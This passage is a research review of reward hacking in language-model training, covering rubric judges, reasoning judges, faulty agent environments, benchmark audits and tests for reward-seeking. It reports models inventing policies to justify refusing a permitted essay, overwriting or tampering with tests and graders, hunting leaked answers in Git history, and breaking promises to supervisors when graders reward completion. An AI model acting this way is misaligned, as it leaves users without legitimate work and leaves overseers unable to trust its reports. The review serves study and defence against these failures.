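| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Even the lower rates are well above the judges' ordinary error rates, but chance probably explains part of the gap. A criterion that switches from unmet to met is often one the judge is unsure about, so new credits will contain more errors than usual even if the policy has learned nothing. As real improvements run out, these chance switches make up a larger share of new credits, so the rising rate alone doesn't prove that exploitation is growing. The scores are stronger evidence, because GPT-4o-mini's score kept climbing in both fields after the panel's had levelled off.

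Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better. Their exploitation rates on medical questions also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

HealthBench provided a check outside both the training judge and the panel. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain over the untrained model to over-optimisation. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

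#### Three ways a judge gives too much credit

The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 wrong credits and sorted the explanations into three types. The refund examples here are invented.

- *Partial compound* (36.0%): the criterion has several parts and the response meets only some. A criterion requires the purchase date and the deadline, and the agent gives only the deadline.
- *Implicit as explicit* (34.6%): the judge fills in something that the response leaves out. The agent promises to "make this right", and the judge counts that as offering store credit.
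- *Imprecise verification* (29.4%): the response is on the right topic but makes a different claim. The criterion asks for the 30-day rule, and the agent mentions that the shop has a returns policy.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that rubric grading in general has these weaknesses. That seems plausible, though a single family of models wrote and classified all the explanations, which may have made the two judges' errors look more alike than they were.

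A developer can split a compound criterion into separate ones, so that a response with only the deadline gets only part of the credit. This would not help with the other two types on the list.

#### An accurate judge with an incomplete rubric

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves something out. The refund rubric, for example, has no criterion for false statements.

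Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by having the panel compare the final medical policy from the GPT-OSS-120B run with the untrained model. The panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Training made answers 2.8 times as long. It raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91, all on scales from 1 to 7.

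The rubrics encouraged this because about 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Less than 9% was on criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or that forbid something. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way an answer could be wrong or padded. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

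These figures overstate how certain it is that the policy got worse. The prompt for judging without a rubric told the models to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. Those instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they penalize the kind of answer that training had produced. HealthBench, however, showed a clear improvement for the same policy. It is itself a rubric, with about three quarters of its weight on things to include, so it may share the fault. The two measures differ in how much they credit a more complete answer that is also longer and less accurate.

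A better training judge reduced the damage. Without the rubric, the panel's overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and by 0.95 when GPT-OSS-120B was. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge may also do better if it reasons at length before scoring. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with ones that score immediately.

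The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge, which scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen models to predict its scores. Some of these judges learned to output only the score. Others first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and then improved through reinforcement learning. The researchers used each judge to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

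Nearly every policy ended up with close to the maximum score from its own training judge. The reference scores differed greatly:

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Policies' final reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, score only | 87.8 | Low |
| The same, with a rubric from the reference judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8 billion, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | Low |
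| 4 billion, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The agreement figures, where 100 is perfect, don't predict this outcome. Among the judges that output only a score, larger ones delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

The policies' outputs show that the apparent success of reasoning judges in the last two rows is misleading. A Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was asked for a 350-word essay on habits worth changing. It refused, citing "platform policy". It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct and an invented policy that banned essays on personal habits, including essays of exactly 350 words. The researchers inspected more than 100 of this model's outputs, and all followed the same pattern.

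The reference judge gave these refusals high scores. Its prompt already contained rules against such tricks, because the researchers had seen similar ones in earlier trials. They rewrote the prompt several times to target these refusals, but the judge still failed to detect them.

The trick also worked on a different judge. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares two models' answers, the Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts. Another Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. It added fake requirements to the user's request that its own answer met and the competing answer did not. Policies trained from Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so training doesn't always produce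 an equally strong version of the trick.

The small judges had probably learned the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that found a way to fool a small judge also fooled the reference judge. The judges that didn't imitate its reasoning likely had different weaknesses, and answers that exploited those didn't fool the reference judge. If so, a falling reference score is good evidence of reward hacking, but a rising one is reassuring only if the reference judge doesn't share the training judge's mistakes. In this case, people found the problem only by reading the outputs.

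### From single answers to agents

All of these experiments trained fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters, to write a single answer without tools, so applying the results to agents that take dozens of actions is an inference.

The basic argument still applies, since it requires only a score that favours some behaviour and a policy that sometimes shows it. It is harder to predict how severe the problem would be. A database check removes the bias that rewards Run D, because persuasive text can't change the check's result. An exploit that requires many coordinated actions may also occur too rarely at the start for training to reinforce it.

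An LLM judge that reads a long record has more chances to miss something. The agent's final message, like any other text, can contain fake policies and self-praise. An agent may also get high rewards because the environment is faulty, even if the judge is accurate.

### How well the remedies work

#### Stronger judges

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B was the change that most clearly helped in these experiments. With GPT-OSS-120B, the exploitation rate did not rise, and HealthBench scores rose steadily instead of falling late in training. But the change did not fix the gaps in the rubric, and Liu and colleagues' policies learned to fool GPT-OSS-120B when it was the reference judge.

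Cost is the main obstacle, because the judge has to score every attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference judge in Yang and colleagues' experiments, costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. In Liu and colleagues' setup, the reasoning judge used as many processors as training the policy did.

#### Stopping in time

If the reference score peaks at step 240, a developer can use the checkpoint from that step. This requires a reference judge, but only for occasional tests.

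Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 test questions. Then they calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. As training succeeds, the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the reference score's peak, while the training score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

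The benefit was small in the experiments. On medical questions with the weak judge, choosing the checkpoint with the best training score lost between 0.45% and 1.81% of the reference score, while choosing by the new signal lost at most 0.13%. Because the signal measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, it probably wouldn't reveal that the rubric is incomplete.

Wang and colleagues instead gave an LLM agent the training logs and asked it to find the step where exploitation began. The agent compared early and late responses, formed a hypothesis and tested it with code. Its best version detected exploitation in all six runs where it occurred, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six. This makes sense because a habit like self-praise may look harmless in one response and become suspicious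 when it spreads to most of them.

#### Rubric Dropout

Yang and colleagues change the reward by removing a random part of each rubric at each training step, always leaving at least three criteria. The judge scores all attempts in a group with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The idea is that a shortcut for satisfying one criterion will no longer earn reward every time.

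| Task | Share of criteria removed | Best reference score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

These results are for the 8-billion-parameter model, with one run per condition. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the reference score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. On both tasks, stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a better model than continuing to train with dropout. A developer who can get regular reference scores therefore gains little from dropout, but one who can't may find it useful, since it requires no extra calls to the judge.

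The mathematics helps explain why the effect is limited. Let $\delta_{k,i}$ be the difference between attempt $i$'s result on criterion $k$ and the group's average. Before the division by the standard deviation, the attempt's advantage is proportional to $u_i = \sum_k w_k \delta_{k,i}$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\, \delta_{k,i}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\, \delta_{k,i}^2$$

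The average advantage shrinks by the same factor for every attempt, so a criterion that the judge gets wrong still favours the same behaviour on average. The noise does change, and it is largest for an attempt that leads because of a single heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks more than it slows general improvement, but this is an intuition they haven't established.

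Removing too many criteria can hurt: with about 60% of them gone, the medical model did slightly worse than with the full rubric, presumably because the remaining criteria covered too little of the task. Many rubrics also contain near-duplicates, so when one criterion is removed, its near-duplicate still rewards the same trick. Removing similarly worded criteria together improved the reference score further for every model size on both tasks.

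POW3R takes the opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria on which attempts differ most. It averaged 27.0 on the medical test, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. Yang and colleagues suspect that it puts the most weight on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

#### Rubrics updated during training

A developer could also change the rubric when a new trick appears. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists several systems that adapt the rubric or the judge alongside the policy, including EvoRubrics, DynamicRubric and ARCO.

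Such updates would address the main weakness of a fixed rubric, which is that someone has to foresee every fault. But the updating process has to recognise a fault first, and a judge that accepts a false claim can't propose a criterion against it. Each update also makes it hard to compare training scores from before and after the change. Mahmoud and colleagues name updated rubrics as a next step but didn't test them.

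#### Testing and repairing rubrics before training

Developers increasingly have language models write the rubrics. Qin and colleagues tested how easily such rubrics can go wrong, using 169 tasks that have no honest answer of the kind requested. In one, the user demands a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the supplied documents contain no trials of prevention. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, as if a lack of evidence proved a lack of effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that explained the problem scored 36.

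In their test, a rubric counts as exploited if a dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one. On the 150 tasks in the main comparison, between 8% and 26% of rubrics were exploited, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. On 45 especially difficult tasks, the lowest rate was 36%. Rubrics based on the researchers' own lists of permitted and forbidden claims were never exploited on those 45 tasks, so the tasks can be graded properly.

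Asking the models to write rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate on the difficult tasks fell from 67% to 49%. The improvements for two other models were smaller and could be due to chance.

The absolute exploitation rates are uncertain because a language model also decided which answers were dishonest. For one set of 45 rubrics and attacks, the rate was 33% when Claude Opus 5 decided, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Qin and colleagues trained no policies, and their attacker could read the rubric, which a policy in training normally can't. The test shows that exploitable answers exist, but a policy would still have to find them.

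RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, present, uses similar attacks to repair a rubric before training begins.

1. A language model writes a first rubric for the request.
2. An attacker writes a flawed answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion. If the rubric for a question about France's capital checks only for "Paris", the attacker might add that Paris is in Asia.
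3. The judge scores the answer. If it gets full marks, a separate model confirms that the flaw is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the flawed answer now loses points and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria are still intact.
5. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row bring no change.

The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets. Accuracy was 70.1% without repair and 74.0% with the best competing method. The concrete attacks were important, since accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws without writing an answer. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

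The researchers then used the rubrics to train three Qwen models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, though often by a small margin. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, the smallest model won 15.6% of comparisons before training, 22.8% after training with the best competing method, and 24.3% after training with RubricArmor, all corrected for answer length. For the 4-billion-parameter model, RubricArmor's lead on this benchmark was only 0.3 percentage points.

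These figures show that the repaired rubrics were useful for training, but they are weak evidence that the repairs reduced reward hacking. The length correction rules out one common trick, but the paper calls its evidence indirect. All the trained models were graded by GPT-4.1, the same judge that scored invented policies and self-praise above real answers in Liu and colleagues' study.

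## Faulty environments that reward the wrong thing

A judge can report exactly what happened and still give a high reward to bad work. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the classic case, from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not by advancing around it. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% higher than human players on average. The game counted the points correctly, but the researchers had wrongly assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race.

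DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a *shaping reward*, an extra reward on the way to the goal that is meant to make learning easier. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are *potential-based*. This means that the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ has the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ measures progress, such as distance along the course, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 1$, a boat that returns to its starting point earns nothing, because its gains and losses cancel out. The targets in CoastRunners paid out again on every lap. A refund environment could have the same fault. If it pays 0.2 for every lookup of the order and 0.6 in all for doing the job properly, an agent that looks up the order four times earns 0.8.

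### Faulty judge or faulty environment?

An LLM judge that passes Run D mistakes a nonexistent credit for a real one. A more accurate judge would fix that error, but not the problem with the boat. We can tell the two problems apart by comparing the reward with the one a flawless judge would give the same attempt under the same scoring rule. If the rewards differ, the original judge misread the attempt. If they match and the reward is still wrong, the fault is in the environment: the task description, the files, the tests, or the simulated people and tools.

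Test suites blur the distinction between judge faults and environment faults, because they are both a judge and part of the task. It makes sense to count their faults as environment faults when the tests run exactly as written but require the wrong thing. Someone then has to repair the task, because replacing the judge's model won't help.

### Five kinds of fault

#### Answers within the agent's reach

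Developers often build coding tasks from bugs that a programmer has already fixed. They give the agent the code as it was before the fix, but the project's Git history, a record of changes to the code, may still contain the solution. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two thirds of the training environments Xiaomi published with its MiMo-V2.6 models had leaks of this kind. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model trained on 147 environments, also reports leaked answers in Xiaomi's collection and in two others, SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench V2.

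Leaks distort training most on hard tasks. Suppose the agent copies a leaked answer in one attempt out of eight, and those attempts always pass. If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, copying accounts for about 14% of the rewarded attempts. If honest attempts succeed 5% of the time, copying accounts for about 74%, and training on that task mostly teaches the agent to look for the leaked answer.

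#### Tests the agent can alter

*AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* found that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, didn't store its test files securely, so an agent could overwrite them and pass every test.

*Steering RL Training* studied a similar weakness by deliberately building a training environment in which a small model's code could replace the function that evaluated it. The model rarely did this before training or in a baseline run, but it learned to do so when training exposed the loophole. The researchers were surprised that it wrote its replacement functions in a variety of ways. They explain that the model's code can redefine the tests if it runs in the same program after the setup code defines them, and they consider this arrangement a realistic mistake for a developer to make.

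#### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task in the benchmark that requires making a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmer created but the task description never mentions. A correct solution that gives the function another name fails before the tests check what it does.

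Checks can also become wrong over time. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a web task whose evaluator looks for a page element that the website has since removed, so the evaluator marks correct actions as incorrect.

#### Tasks that cannot be done

Another task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a code change that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. According to OpenAI, models often fix the described bug correctly and then fail the tests for the other two. An agent can't pass just by following the description, though it might pass by guessing or by knowing the original fix.

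An impossible task may do little harm in training on its own, since the policy learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. It becomes dangerous when the same environment also leaks the answer, because training then reinforces only the attempts that find it.

#### Simulated users and tools that accept false statements

This fault is less well documented than the others, so the example here is the refund task. Suppose a language model simulates the shop's software. The agent makes up an order number and requests a credit for it, and the simulated tool replies that the credit has gone through. A judge reads the tool log correctly and finds a valid request and a confirmation, but a real shop system would have rejected the number. The agent could also claim that a manager had approved a cash refund, and the simulated tool might accept the claim because it has no record of approvals.

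A simulated customer can cause the same problem. If she thanks the agent for a credit that doesn't exist and ends the conversation, an environment that rewards satisfied customers will reward the agent's false claim. A simulated customer can also make the agent fail, for example by forgetting what she bought and giving the wrong order number, and the agent may have no way to detect the mistake.

Even rare errors by a simulated tool can affect training, just as a judge's rare false positives can. If the tool accepts confident requests more often than hesitant ones, the policy can learn to sound confident.

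A real database, as in the τ²-bench retail environments, removes much of this problem. A simulator that keeps a structured record removes some of it, as long as the record contains the relevant facts. A simulated customer may still believe a false claim, but a judge can query the database instead of relying on what the customer believes.

### What the audits found

Benchmarks have received the most detailed audits. After reviewing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, tested eight agent benchmarks by attacking them.

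| Tasks | Purpose | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Benchmark | At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently | 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws |
| SWE-bench Pro | Benchmark | A filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks; AI agents and five engineers per task then reviewed those | Agent-based review: 27.4% of the 731 broken; engineers: 34.1% |
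| Eight agent benchmarks | Benchmark | An agent tried to score points without solving any tasks | About 100% on six, 98% on GAIA, 73% on OSWorld |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 environments | Training | Not stated | Two thirds leaked answers through Git logs |
| Environments for Avalon-M1 | Training | The developers' own audit | 305 fixes in 114 repositories |

A fault that makes a benchmark's score misleading also changes the model when it occurs in a training environment. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts how the effects can reach other graded tasks. The benchmark audits are relevant to training because developers build many training tasks the same way, from the history of public code. The audits show which faults this method produces, but not how common those faults are in any particular training set.

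#### The two SWE-bench audits

OpenAI found flaws in 82 of the 138 problems it audited, which is 59.4% of the audited problems but 16.4% of the full set of 500. In 49 of them, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. In 26, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention, and 7 had other problems. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, which would have left little room for real progress.

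However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter that the description left out, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered when that parameter was added to the software. A model can thus memorize a leaked answer, and changing the environment will not remove that answer from its memory.

OpenAI looked only at problems that a model often failed. This is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it would miss most tests that are too lenient, because models would usually pass those problems.

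The SWE-bench Pro audit also chose tasks for review based on models' attempts at them, but it looked for lenient tests as well. Investigator agents could inspect the code and run the tests, which helped them distinguish an incomplete description from one that a programmer could clarify by reading nearby files. The agents repeated the investigation several times, and a researcher made the final decision. The engineers judged each task on their own before consulting the automated analysis.

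The two reviews disagreed most about lenient tests. Lenient tests were the problem engineers named most often on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-based review found them on only 4.1%. In training, a lenient test reinforces incomplete work. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that the first filter had flagged, so neither counted faults in the other 445.

A model can still pass a broken task. The best model passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks aren't known to be broken, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests can explain about 69 of those passes. On the remaining 36 or more, the model met hidden or misleading requirements, perhaps by guessing well from the surrounding code, or perhaps because it had seen the solution before.

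#### The Berkeley test and the training environments

The Berkeley researchers set out to build an agent that would cheat, so their result shows that the eight benchmarks could be exploited, but not that ordinary agents had exploited them. However, Buntz cites findings by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tampered with graders in 2025. On certain tasks in METR's RE-Bench, where the model could see the scoring function, every attempt involved reward hacking.

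The evidence on Xiaomi's environments is weaker. CMLKevin and Sun give the two-thirds figure in a short post that proposes an auditing project and invites funding. The post links to an article by the evaluation company Vals AI on reward hacking in MiMo but doesn't explain how anyone counted the leaks. The separate finding by Zarov and colleagues makes it more credible that leaks exist, but it doesn't confirm how many there are.

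Xiaomi's own report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), puts the share of confirmed hacks below 2%. This may be consistent with the other figure, because an environment can contain an answer that agents rarely look for, and the published environments may differ from those used to train Xiaomi's largest models. The 2% figure also excludes hacks that nobody detected. It isn't evidence that the environments are safe for other models, which may search more persistently.

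Zarov and colleagues also found broken tasks in the R2E-Gym and TMax-15K collections. The reward hacks they list include using lookup tables and, on some tasks, giving a constant answer. Both let an agent earn points without doing the intended work.

### Repairs and their limits

The most direct fix is to separate the judge from the agent. Closing the agent's session before scoring, as NeMo Gym does, stops the agent from acting during scoring. It doesn't undo changes the agent has already made, so the judge also needs its own clean copy of the tests. If the tests have to run the agent's code, that code should not be able to modify the program that records the result.

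Keeping the agent from finding the answer is harder. In *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen team removed the links from each task's code to its online original, along with other branches and version labels. Later in training, the agents tried to restore the connection or download the project again, and the team had to strengthen its defences. Cutting off the network blocks these routes, but it also rules out tasks that require web research, and it doesn't fix incomplete task descriptions or unfair tests.

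Developers can also run a trusted solution and discard the task if it fails. This catches missing files, broken software and tests that nobody can pass. SWE-bench already includes such a check, since its tests must fail before the original fix is applied and pass afterward. The task with the unnamed function and the one with the two undescribed bugs both pass this check because their tests were written for those exact fixes. A better check is to have someone solve the task from the description alone. Running an agent that does nothing or always gives the same answer also helps, since it should earn no reward.

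Developers can find tests that are too easy to satisfy by running agents that look for shortcuts. Xiaomi does this before training, though it acknowledges in its report that some shortcuts get past the screening. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a loop that finds shortcuts and repairs the judge. When an agent earns a reward by exploiting the environment, the system uses that attempt to revise the judge's code, then checks that an honest solution still passes, because a judge could also block exploits by rejecting almost everything. The researchers also test the repaired judge against stronger agents that took no part in the loop, since a weak agent may miss shortcuts that a stronger one would find. Developers learn little from even a thorough search for shortcuts about correct solutions that the tests reject.

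Reading high-scoring trajectories can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to look for. Xiaomi screens tasks beforehand and also audits finished attempts. The main limitation is that there is too much text to read in full. If 1% of successful attempts use a shortcut, a reader who checks 100 of them at random has a 37% chance of seeing none. By the time someone notices a pattern, training may have reinforced it for many steps. If the model remembered an answer, the trajectory may not show it. Developers also need to read some low-scoring attempts, because these include any correct work that the tests rejected.

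Removing broken tasks takes less work than repairing them, but it can skew the remaining set. If developers remove every task that models fail, they lose the difficult but fair ones from which a better policy could learn. They also keep tasks with leaks or lenient tests, because high success rates make those tasks look sound. Removal works best when someone has identified a specific fault, though even then correcting the task's description may be enough to fix it.

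Repairing an environment also doesn't remove habits that a model has already learned elsewhere. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models unseen coding problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find it by searching the project's history, and sometimes the wider file system, for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers. That is consistent with leaks accounting for most of the reward on hard tasks, but testing finished models can't establish where the habit came from.

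## When the agent learns to pursue the grade itself

A model that searches for a leaked answer where none exists may be repeating a habit that training once rewarded, or it may be working out how to satisfy whatever will grade it. The two can look identical in a trajectory, but they lead to different behaviour when the model learns something new about how it is graded.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, study *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be the judge in training, the scorer of a test or a monitor that watches the model in use. Here, a model "believes" something if it acts as though it were true.

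Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. Suppose two refund agents both announce credits they never issued, as in Run D. The first does so out of habit, and the second, a reward-seeker, does so because it expects the judge to read only the conversation. If both learn that the judge now queries the database, the first keeps making false claims, while the second starts issuing the credits it announces. The reward-seeker then behaves correctly, but only as long as it believes that someone checks the database.

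The definition doesn't specify why a model wants a grader's approval. It may want approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on the current episode, and warns that similar motivations may be at least as plausible. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out, in a shorter account of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, that a model can also think about its graders and then ignore them. Reasoning about oversight is therefore not enough to show that a model is seeking reward.

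### Signs in existing models

In one example from Højmark and colleagues, an OpenAI model in training was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a less obvious case. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, the company noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Some training environments had mentioned one, and the behaviour had spread from those to other tasks. The model also gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

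Counting such remarks is a poor way to measure reward-seeking, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two OpenAI checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite a monitor that analyzes a model's internal activity instead of its text. It detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

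### The contrastive-belief test

A behavioural test has to compare two situations that differ only in what the model believes about its grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable because a capable model may suspect a test, as GPT-5.5 did in one trial, where it wrote its code the way users preferred. Højmark and colleagues therefore change the model's belief through *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains the model further on invented articles, memos and papers that treat a claim as fact.

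1. The researchers pick two interchangeable ways of writing Python code, such as building a list in a single expression (a list comprehension) or with an explicit loop. Neither is more correct. They use three such pairs, and the other two concern quotation marks and the handling of errors.
2. They pick an authority that will disagree with the grader. It can be the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law, which serves as a control because it should matter little to a model that is writing code.
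3. A language model writes about 4,600 documents on each authority's preference. The documents never describe how AI models respond to these preferences, because the trained model could simply copy that behaviour.
4. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions and users prefer loops. Another copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped.
5. Both copies solve the same programming tasks, and the researchers measure how often each copy uses list comprehensions.

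The measure of reward-seeking is the gap between the two copies:

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often feature $f$ appears in the code when the grader $G$ prefers it and the opposing authority $D$ prefers the alternative, $\neg f$. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader.

Without an opposing authority, the result would be ambiguous, because a model that learns that the grader favors list comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and write them to please the users. This happened in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favored list comprehensions and reasoned that the leadership must want them as well.

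Differences between percentages can also mislead, since a model that already uses a feature 95% of the time has little room to use it more. For averages over several features and tasks, the researchers therefore use log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the two rates in the gap above, in that order. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 95% to 98% are both increases of about 1.

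#### The trend during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies to cover every pair of authorities, all three coding features and both directions, then ran the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

The average gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed it. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The model had therefore become more sensitive to the grader specifically, rather than to authorities in general. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but weaker and less consistent on two other sets of tasks.

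#### Honesty that depends on the grader

The choice between a loop and a list comprehension is harmless, so the researchers repeated the test with a choice about honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task.

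| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often after training on documents that said the grader rewards finishing the task as it had before training on any documents. When the documents instead said that the grader rewards honesty, the model mostly kept its promise, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. On another test, in which the model can falsify regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

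Both sets of documents also had a side effect, which was that the early checkpoint broke its promise much less often. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest overall. This makes the individual percentages harder to interpret, but it affects the gap between the two copies less, because both trained on text about honesty.

#### Models with known aims

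The researchers checked the method on models whose aims they knew, since nobody knows in advance what a commercial model is aiming at. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified the authority each model had been trained to please every time. For example, with the grader set against users, the model trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 percentage points on list comprehensions.

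But on the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which may not have overcome the original gpt-oss-120b's preference for the grader. This is plausible, but the test still gave the wrong result on the comparison that matters most for detecting reward-seeking.

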